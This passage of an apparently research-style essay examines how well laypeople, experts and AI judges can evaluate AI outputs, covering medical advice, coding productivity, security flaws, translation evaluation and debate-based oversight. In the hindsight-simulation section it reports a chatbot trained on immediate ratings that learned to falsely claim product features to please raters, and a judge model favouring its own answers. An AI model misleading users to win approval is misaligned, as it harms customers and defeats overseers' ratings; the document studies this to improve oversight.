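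On tests of factual knowledge, however, the larger model got worse. It answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before the imitation training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model's answer about a machine-learning method had an overview, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but every point in it was wrong.

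Gudibande and colleagues left out prompts about code and prompts in other languages because they did not expect crowd workers to review them reliably. The workers could have missed even more if those prompts had been included.

Later studies make it harder to say which features of style matter. In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, the model's legal advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so a longer answer is not always more persuasive. The model's advice was also harder to read according to a standard formula. Perhaps laypeople took difficult language as a sign of quality, but nobody has tested that explanation. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the doctors' and AI answers did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score, yet laypeople said they understood the AI answers better. This may be because the doctors wrote in a hurry. One of their published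 answers misspells "circulation", and another repeats the patient's question before answering it.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* examined how chatbots' answers to patients differ from physicians' answers. The chatbots reassured people more, praised them for seeking help, gave their answers more structure and seemed less rushed. Online participants preferred the chatbots' answers and saw the most empathy in those they thought a physician had written.

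Experts respond to many of the same features. The dietitians and psychologists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues often chose an answer because it was clear, well organised or encouraging. One psychologist praised an answer for being short, and another praised a different answer for being thorough. These preferences were partly professional judgments. The psychologist who liked the short answer worried that more information might frighten a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

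Experts may be better at judging accuracy separately from style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals rated ten messages by GPT and ten by doctors. The professionals rated GPT's messages higher for empathy and readability but not for accuracy. This is weak evidence because there were so few messages, and the result could also mean that the professionals could not tell which messages were more accurate.

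Language models have a mixed record as judges. In 2023, GPT-4 rated the imitation models much as the crowd workers did, so style apparently misled it too. The two newer models that Chi and colleagues used agreed substantially with their clinically trained raters, and so did better than laypeople at spotting endorsement. But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three leading models ranked AI systems that answer doctors' questions, and none came close to the specialists' ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the models scored 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored lowest.

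### When experts disagree

Most of these studies treat the experts' verdict as correct. If an expert misses a fault, the output is recorded as sound, and a layperson who spots the fault appears to be wrong. The studies can therefore show how often laypeople disagree with experts, but not how often experts are wrong. Disagreement among experts gives some evidence of expert error, because two experts who choose different answers to the same question cannot both be right.

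Let a be the probability that an expert picks the answer that most experts would pick. If experts choose independently and a is the same for every pair of answers, two experts agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

The dietitians' 75% agreement corresponds to an a of about 0.85, so each departed from the usual choice roughly one time in seven. The usual choice may still be wrong, since experts can make the same mistake.

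Experts agree much less about AI-written research. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two participants comparing the same pair agreed 58% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, which corresponds to an a of 0.7. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert more often, 68% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and some participants may have been close to laypeople on the reports they read, since a degree in computer science does not make someone an expert on every topic in the field. Even so, a developer who recruited raters by their qualifications would get people much like these.

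Mental health is a more worrying case because the experts were clearly qualified. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 replies from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

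Reliability can also be low because the replies are about equally good, so there is little real difference to measure. But similar quality would not explain why some raters were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture.

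Part of the problem is that a psychiatrist cannot tell from a reply alone whether it will help someone in distress, because that depends on who the person is and what happens over the following months. Even an expert therefore has a low p on that question. The psychiatrists also disagreed about what a good reply should do. Until somebody settles that, there is no agreed fault to find, so p has no definite value for anyone. Averaging the scores would not help much, because a reply halfway between two approaches may satisfy neither.

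Expertise can still affect how much evaluators agree. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with MFA degrees (postgraduate training in the arts) and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by human writers with passages by AI systems. On which passage better matched a given style, agreement was 0.58 among the trained readers and 0.10 among the others, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the AI systems had worked from prompts, the trained readers strongly favoured the human passages for style, while the others had no significant preference.

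### What laypeople can judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) asserts that crowdsourced evaluation "fails for tasks that require domain knowledge". That seems broadly right about correctness, but laypeople can judge other attributes of a health answer. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), workers who rated a health chatbot's answers found accuracy hard to judge, even when the researchers wanted only a general impression. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. The human raters also marked answers down for language weaknesses that GPT-4o and another model tended to overlook. People who speak a language every day are experts on whether a sentence sounds natural, regardless of their medical knowledge.

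The intended reader is the best judge of some attributes. Only she can tell whether an explanation makes sense to her. A dietitian who rates its clarity has to guess what a client would follow, and so does a hired rater, unless she resembles that client. But people can feel they understand an answer without understanding it correctly. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople rated their understanding of the low-accuracy answers 4.48 out of 5.

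Laypeople can sometimes judge completeness too. In the bowel-disease study, patients and physicians disagreed about accuracy, but both found ChatGPT's answers more complete than the doctors'. A patient can check whether an answer covers everything she asked, but she may not notice if it omits a warning she has never heard of.

Empathy is harder to classify. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combined earlier studies and found that people rated AI replies as more empathetic than physicians' replies by about one standard deviation, a large difference. Patients, clinicians and outside raters all tended to rate the AI higher. But the bowel-disease patients saw more empathy in the doctors' answers, while the physicians saw no difference. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health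 professionals found explanations of end-of-life care by AI and by physicians about equally empathetic.

Trained raters can also mean something more specific by empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers scored replies higher than experts did on 18 of 21 components of empathic communication, and their ratings agreed poorly with the experts'. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts knew the theories behind those components. A person in distress is still the authority on whether a reply comforted her, but she may need an expert to judge whether it followed good counselling practice.

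The same distinction applies to fiction. The readers without MFA training had no significant preference on style but preferred the prompted AI systems' passages on writing quality, while the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The untrained readers also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Such low agreement would be a bad sign if they were checking a drug dose, but people who enjoy different books are not making a mistake. A publisher should ask the public which passage they would enjoy and trained readers which one faithfully imitates an author's style.

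## What using an output reveals and what it leaves hidden

Few faults are as easy to learn from as the accountant's double-counted refunds. The error showed up within a month, was simple to trace, and would have recurred every month until someone fixed the query.

The user only had to find the fault to correct his books. But if a developer hires him to rate outputs he will never use, he can draw only on what he has already learned from using others.

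### When use teaches

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that some observable cue reliably goes with the outcome, and the professional must have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet these conditions, and some detect an infection before the blood test does. People who pick individual stocks have no such reliable cue, because the price already reflects any public one. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also require a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

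People can learn about an AI output's faults by using it only if roughly four conditions hold. The consequence of a fault has to arrive soon, while the user still remembers the output, and similar faults have to recur often enough for the user to notice a pattern. They also have to be able to trace the consequence to the output and compare it with what would have happened otherwise.

Quick and frequent feedback can mislead someone who has nothing to compare it with. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true. He could have discovered the problem by not touching some of the patients he suspected. Similarly, an employer who screens job applicants with an AI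 system sees how the people he hired perform but not how the rejected applicants would have, so he may never learn that the system rejects good candidates.

A practitioner's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

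The same person can also learn a great deal about one attribute and very little about another. Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven expertise normal and give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. So a developer can't assume that a practitioner who has spent ten years using AI outputs, or doing the work they replace, has learned about every attribute he might have to rate.

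### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can learn from use too. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out research ideas that expert reviewers had already scored as written proposals. The ideas were mostly about new ways of prompting language models; 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the 43 researchers received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each idea.

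| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished work | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals and lower on every measure as finished work. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures.

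Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and some said so in their comments, while reviewers of the finished work could see whether it did. The second group also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy use of computing power. A careful reader might have spotted some of these problems in the proposal. The researchers had changed details of the experiments. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the result.

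The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make the idea behind it less new. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how much the ideas resembled earlier work. Or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else, since their overall scores closely followed their scores on the other measures. If so, seeing the outcome can also distort judgments of attributes it has no bearing on.

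Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models' ideas. The experiment still suggests that effectiveness was an experience attribute even for experts, who had a low p when they read the proposals. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, carrying out one idea to learn how effective it was cost about $2,700 before computing costs. The experiment did not test whether reviewers who see the results judge the next proposals any better.

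### Developers who thought AI made them faster

People can also use a tool for months without correcting a false belief about it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and 246 tasks were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and then-current versions of Claude.

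Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, where 1 is a perfect match. They also got quick, frequent feedback by recording their time after every task. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Each developer completed about 15 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. A 19% slowdown adds about 20 minutes to a two-hour task, which a developer could easily miss among such varied tasks. Even with all 246 tasks combined, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

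The way AI changed the work may also have contributed to the mistake. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said this took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on that point. They also found no clear sign that developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

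The shop's staff could learn how slow the revenue query was by waiting for it. A developer who wants to know how much time AI saves on a task has to compare how long it takes with AI and without it, and he observes only one of those times.

The slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported early results from a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of the developers METR asked, 30% to 50% had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR therefore called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much had changed since early 2025.

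Developers who felt that AI was speeding them up in early 2025 were often wrong, and those who felt the same a year later were probably right. Neither group could tell from the feeling alone whether it was right. As more developers stop working without AI, fewer of them have anything to compare it with. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported a smaller gain in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial.

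### Security flaws in code that works

Some faults have no effect in ordinary use. Suppose an AI system writes the search box for an online shop, and the code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A customer who searches for "blue shoes" gets the right results, but an attacker who types a fragment of a database command may be able to copy the customer list. Thousands of customers can use the search box without exposing the flaw, because none of them is trying to break in.

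Similar flaws have been common in AI-written code that otherwise works. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that AI agents wrote in its tests. The figure was about half in an earlier set of tests described in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) looked at publicly available applications whose makers had relied on AI to write the code, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. It rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity. These applications were already in use, and many presumably seemed to work.

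A long run without trouble is only weak evidence that the owner's search box is secure. Suppose half of all such search boxes have a security flaw, and the owner of a flawed one has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw within a year. After a quiet year, the probability that his search box is flawed falls only from 50% to 49%. If the fault were instead a miscalculated total that he had a 95% chance of noticing within a year, the probability would fall from 50% to 5%. The owner is right to trust the code's arithmetic after a year of correct totals, but he may wrongly extend that trust to its security.

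Someone who uses insecure AI-written code may not discover the flaw even after an attack. He may never learn that someone copied the customer list, and if he does, he may blame a stolen password. It can also take a long time for a flaw to become dangerous or be noticed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found potentially insecure patterns in 5,142 sets of AI-written changes to software projects, and notes that some may become dangerous only after somebody changes other code. In one project, an unsafe database command stayed in place for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

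Programming experience doesn't seem to ensure that developers notice security flaws in AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers working with AI coding assistants. Most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and several recalled catching particular flaws in the past. Yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems without being told about them. This was true across experience levels, though 14 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

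This evidence doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons are still few and small. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that studies of people using AI assistants also disagree. In one, 47 students and professionals wrote significantly less secure code with AI and were more likely to overestimate its security. In another test, an AI assistant was given situations where human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, and it reproduced them only about a third of the time. But customers would find a human programmer's flaw just as hard to notice, so evaluators have the same problem whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

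A security specialist can attack the search box before the shop puts it into service. This inspection can make the flaw a search attribute for her. But each attack takes time, and she may already have more AI-written code to review than she can handle. The practitioner who uses the same code every day might find most of its other faults and still treat its security as a credence attribute.

### Rating with hindsight

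RLHF ratings usually don't reflect what people would learn from using the output. A developer could wait to ask for a rating until the results of using it are known, but that takes time and exposes people to bad advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried simulating the results instead.

The main test used an online shop where a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer can't. She might want a television with 8K resolution, ask the chatbot which ones have it, and then decide whether to buy. In ordinary RLHF, she rates the chatbot right after deciding. In hindsight simulation, a language model first works out what would follow from her decision, such as whether the television she bought has 8K resolution, and she rates the chatbot only after learning this.

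Liang and colleagues scored each customer to measure whether the advice helped. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase did not meet her requirement scored −1. If the purchase met it, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who paid $2,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,600 would score 0.8.

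During training, language models played both customers and raters. When the ratings came immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose over time while the benefit to customers fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people.

| Average result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
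|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

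Simulated hindsight can help even when the simulation is imperfect. An ordinary rater has to predict the results of a chatbot's advice, and the chatbot can use false claims to make that prediction more favorable. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, false claims can't change the outcome it simulates for a particular purchase, so the chatbot has much less to gain from misleading the customer.

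The shop was an easy case, though, because a table recorded every feature and somebody always had the evidence the customer lacked. The participants also followed shopping requirements the researchers gave them and read answers prepared in advance. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with several stages and complicated causes would need more elaborate simulations.

A developer could do something similar for the revenue query by running it on records whose correct total she already knows, then showing the rater the $4,000 gap. But to simulate a break-in through the search box, she would need a simulator that can find the flaw, and if she had one, she could tell the rater about the flaw directly. Simulated hindsight therefore works best when someone already has the relevant evidence and the rater doesn't.

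Real outcomes could fill part of this gap. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past research to predict whether a new idea will work, so that researchers wouldn't have to carry out every idea. Such a model would learn only from observed and recorded outcomes, and might do badly on ideas unlike those already tried.

### Rare, slow and irreversible harms

Some harms are obvious once they occur but too rare for any one user to learn from. Suppose an AI system gives a dangerously wrong drug dose once in 1,000 answers, and a pharmacist uses 200 of its answers a year. She has an 18% chance of receiving at least one wrong dose in a year, and a 37% chance of receiving none in five years. In that case, she would have seen no sign that the system is unreliable.

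Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem with personal loans. Few borrowers default, so loan officers find it hard to learn which ones will. Lenders have largely replaced the officers' judgment with algorithms that combine weak signals from many cases. Pooling cases could help with the wrong doses too. If 5,000 pharmacists each used 200 answers a year, together they would receive about 1,000 wrong doses. An organisation that collected their reports could learn about the fault even though few pharmacists would see it twice. This would work only for errors that at least some pharmacists recognise and report.

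Early feedback can create false confidence when harms are slow to appear. Kahneman and Klein observe that psychotherapists and financial professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister knows within minutes whether the reply comforted her. If following the advice damages the relationship over the next two years, she may never trace the damage to the advice, and she can't know what would have happened if she had ignored it. By then the developer may also have replaced the model, in which case even a clear lesson would come too late to correct it.

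When a harm is irreversible, people have to learn from someone else's case or from imagined ones. In the neonatal units that Kahneman and Klein describe, the nurses could not at first explain how they recognised infections. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents, worked out which signs they had relied on, and taught those signs to new nurses, who could then look for signs they had never seen themselves. Developers could prepare evaluators in the same way, using records of outputs that caused serious harm.

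Klein also recommends a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. An evaluator could do this before approving an AI output, but a layperson who has never heard of database attacks will not write down that someone stole the customer list through the search box.

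## Rarer and subtler errors as models improve

Developers tend to notice and fix obvious faults first, so a growing share of the faults that remain are subtle. An evaluator can therefore lose the ability to judge a model's outputs even if their own skill stays the same.

Suppose a rater finds 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones. An early model gives her 10,000 outputs, of which 2,625 have an obvious fault and 375 a subtle one. She finds 2,400 of these 3,000 faults, so her p is 0.8. A later model gives her 10,000 outputs with only 75 obvious faults and 125 subtle ones. Both kinds are rarer and neither is harder to spot, but she finds only 80 of the 200, so her p falls to 0.4. Correctness, which was a search attribute for her, now hardly counts as one. Her p can fall this way even if the model never learns to please its raters.

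### What a rejection is worth

Suppose the rater also raises false alarms, rejecting 10% of sound outputs whichever model they come from. That rate is plausible, since the lay raters described earlier rejected 5% of the high-accuracy medical answers and reported endorsement in 14% of the replies that had none.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Early model | Rarer faults, same detection | Rarer and subtler faults |
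|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 3,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of faults she finds | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Correct rejections | 2,400 | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 700 | 980 | 980 |
| Rejections that are right | 77% | 14% | 8% |
| Approved outputs that are faulty | 8.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Her rejections become less reliable mainly because faults are rarer. When only 2% of outputs are faulty, she sees so many sound ones that her false alarms far outnumber her correct rejections. Even if she found every fault, only 17% of her rejections would be right. To get back to 77% while finding 80% of faults, she would have to cut her false alarms from 10% of sound outputs to about 0.5%.

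Someone who only wants good outputs has little reason to complain, because the outputs she approves are much better than before. But if a developer trains a model on her rejections, more than nine in ten of those rejections would now teach the model to avoid something that was fine.

Information theory can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. With the early model, each of her verdicts gives about 0.35 bits about whether the output is faulty. That falls to 0.04 bits when faults become rarer and to 0.01 when they also become subtler. Some of this fall is harmless, since there is less to find out when nearly every output is sound. However, her verdicts also resolve a smaller share of the uncertainty that remains, about 6% compared with 40% for the early model.

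Comparing two answers doesn't avoid the problem. If 30% of answers are faulty, 42% of random pairs contain one sound answer and one faulty one. At a 2% fault rate, only about 4% do. In nearly all the other pairs both answers are sound, so the rater chooses by something else, such as tone. The model may still learn a better tone from her choices, but it learns almost nothing about correctness.

Requiring the rater to point to the fault helps because a colleague can then check her objection and reject many of the false alarms. This isn't possible when she gives only a score.

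### Machine translation and its raters

Machine translation is the most complete example of evaluators struggling to keep up with improving models. Researchers have compared translation systems every year since 2006 at what is now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and have repeatedly had to change how they judge the systems.

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English (*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. They pointed out that parity didn't mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not extend to other subjects or languages.

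Under this definition, raters who miss faults make parity easier to reach. Suppose 10% of human-translated sentences and 20% of machine-translated sentences contain a fault, and raters reject 10% of sound sentences. Raters who find 80% of the faults would reject 17% of the human translations and 24% of the machine translations. Raters who find only 20% of the faults would reject 11% of the human translations and 12% of the machine translations. The first group would have to judge about 500 sentences of each kind, and the second about 16,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

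Two groups of researchers soon re-examined the claim. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) looked separately at the part of the test originally written in Chinese and found that human translations scored significantly higher than machine translations there, both in their own evaluation and in Microsoft's. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine.

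Läubli and colleagues (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the human translation with the best machine translation, which Microsoft's raters had scored as equally good. The professionals preferred the human version when they judged whole documents. Some faults are visible only in the whole document, such as a company's name that is translated one way in the first sentence and another way in the third. To catch these, even a professional translator needs to see the full text, just as the data engineer needed to open the sales table.

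According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Microsoft's team followed the best practice of the time, which relied on non-expert raters. Another evaluation, in which some systems scored at or above the human level, followed the same practice, but the researchers who ran it warned against treating their results as evidence of parity.

Non-experts can also mistake good translations for bad ones. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers favour literal machine translations and rank human translations lower when these diverge from the reference, a translation supplied for comparison. A rater who doesn't see the source text has little besides the reference to judge by, so a good free translation can look wrong to her.

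Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave professional translators the full context and found that they ranked translation systems differently from crowd workers. The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which annotators mark each error and its severity, and the score is calculated from those marks. In the version WMT used in 2025, a minor error generally carries a one-point penalty and a major error a five-point penalty.

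These studies show that non-experts could miss differences that professionals saw in the same translations, though some of those differences may have been matters of professional taste rather than errors. None of the studies followed the same raters as systems improved, so they don't directly show anyone's p falling.

### Harder tests for better systems

By 2025, professional annotators often preferred machine translations to human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, was in the top group for 14.

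The systems may have overtaken the translators, or the annotators may have missed faults in fluent machine text. Two of the organisers, Kocmi and Lavie, told Slator, a news site about the translation industry, that claims of human parity are unreliable and that human evaluators miss different subsets of errors. If two annotators each find 40% of faults independently, together they find 64%. But if either can reject an output, their false alarms add up too. If each has the 10% false-alarm rate from the table and 2% of outputs are faulty, only about 6% of the outputs they reject would be faulty.

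One way to get more information from annotators is to give them outputs that are more likely to contain faults. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used software to estimate how hard each news, speech and social-media text would be to translate, and kept the hardest. They took their English news only from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style. People then judged only the half of the texts that the translation systems had translated most differently.

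These choices make each verdict more useful for comparing systems, but the results no longer show how often a system errs on ordinary text. The organisers also chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. A translator who catches a clumsy sentence in a short story might miss a fluent mistake in a patent or medical report.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare competing translations from every system, without first using automatic scores to drop the weak ones. In 2025, professionals wrote the reference translations from scratch. The 2026 references, where WMT provided any, were machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed, so they could still contain some machine errors.

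### Automatic metrics and human annotators

If people miss more faults, software might do better. So far, whether it matches human annotators depends on the task. Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were the best automatic judges of which translation system was better overall, but on individual passages they did worse than three older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. Automatic judges also remained significantly behind people at finding translation errors and rating their severity.

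A judge can be wrong about many passages and still rank systems correctly, because some of its mistakes cancel out when averaged over hundreds of passages. Such a judge is good enough for a competition but less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is faulty.

Automatic scores can also rank systems wrongly. In 2025, the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that produce several translations and use an automatic measure to choose among them.

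Developers are using language models as judges anyway. *North Small Translate* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, used GPT-5.6 Sol to score translations, on the grounds that the strongest language models track human judgment well and older trained metrics no longer do. This reasoning fits the 2025 results for ranking translation systems, but not those for individual passages.

Smaller models may be enough to rank systems. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings more closely than traditional metrics did. But high agreement with people is only partly reassuring, because a model that overrates fluent text, as people do, would agree with them and miss the same faults.

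*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked machine translations edited by people first or second in every language pair where they appeared. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. The edited versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have given lower scores to translations that departed from the structure of the original, much as crowd workers do. The FACET team could not tell which without human judgments, and even those might not settle it if the annotators also prefer translations that follow the original's structure.

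### When polish is cheap

Laypeople fall back on surface cues such as grammar and a confident tone, which are informative as long as careful writing tends to go with careful work. A tax guide full of spelling mistakes gives them some reason to doubt its figures. If a model writes every answer equally well, they lose that clue.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, measured a similar loss in job applications and business pitches. In experiments in 2023, 343 people wrote pitches for a field they had experience in and for one they didn't. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience typically read eight pitches each. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had experience in the field.

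ChatGPT raised the average rating of a pitch only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, but it made the pitches more alike. Readers rated experienced writers' pitches 0.18 points higher than other writers' without ChatGPT and 0.13 points higher with it, though this drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT didn't change readers' average estimate of the chance that a writer had experience, which was 45% in both cases. But readers found it harder to tell which writers had experience when ChatGPT was used, and were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for further evidence, such as a background check.

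Cowgill and colleagues report that errors increased by 4% to 9% on logarithmic measures. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Readers also had little accuracy to lose. Across all the pitches, they rated 36% of experienced writers and 32% of inexperienced writers as more than 60% likely to have experience.

AI can also make screening more accurate if it helps experts enough more than it helps novices. In the paper's model, the quality of a pitch depends on the writer's expertise, effort, luck and the boost she gets from AI. Let c be the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive when experts gain more. If expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2, the squared correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch is

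(1 + c)² / (4 + 2c).

A reader's average squared error is 1 minus this figure, or 0.5 without AI. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, c is 0 and the boost only adds noise, raising the error to 0.75. If c is 1, the error falls to 0.33. Under these assumptions, AI improves screening once c exceeds about 0.62, so a slight advantage for experts is not enough.

The experiments offer some evidence of such an improvement. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and readers' squared errors fell by about 16% on the logarithmic measure. For writers from English-speaking countries, it helped novices more, and errors rose by about 19%. The groups did not differ significantly on a second measure of accuracy. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still knew their industry's terms and could guide ChatGPT better than novices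 could. That advantage could have shrunk since 2023 if newer models need less guidance.

The readers in these experiments were judging people, whereas a rater judges the answer itself. Its style can help her spot errors if the model writes more hesitantly when it is likely to be wrong, but not if all its answers sound equally confident.

### Weaker judges in a debate game

Researchers can vary the gap between judge and model more easily if the judge is also a model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with a debate game in which two language models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A third model read the transcript and chose the winner, without access to any source article behind the question.

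Engels and colleagues rated the models as judges and as debaters on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On their main set of questions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at winning debates. Two other sets gave similar results, while on a fourth, models with higher general ratings were barely better even at judging.

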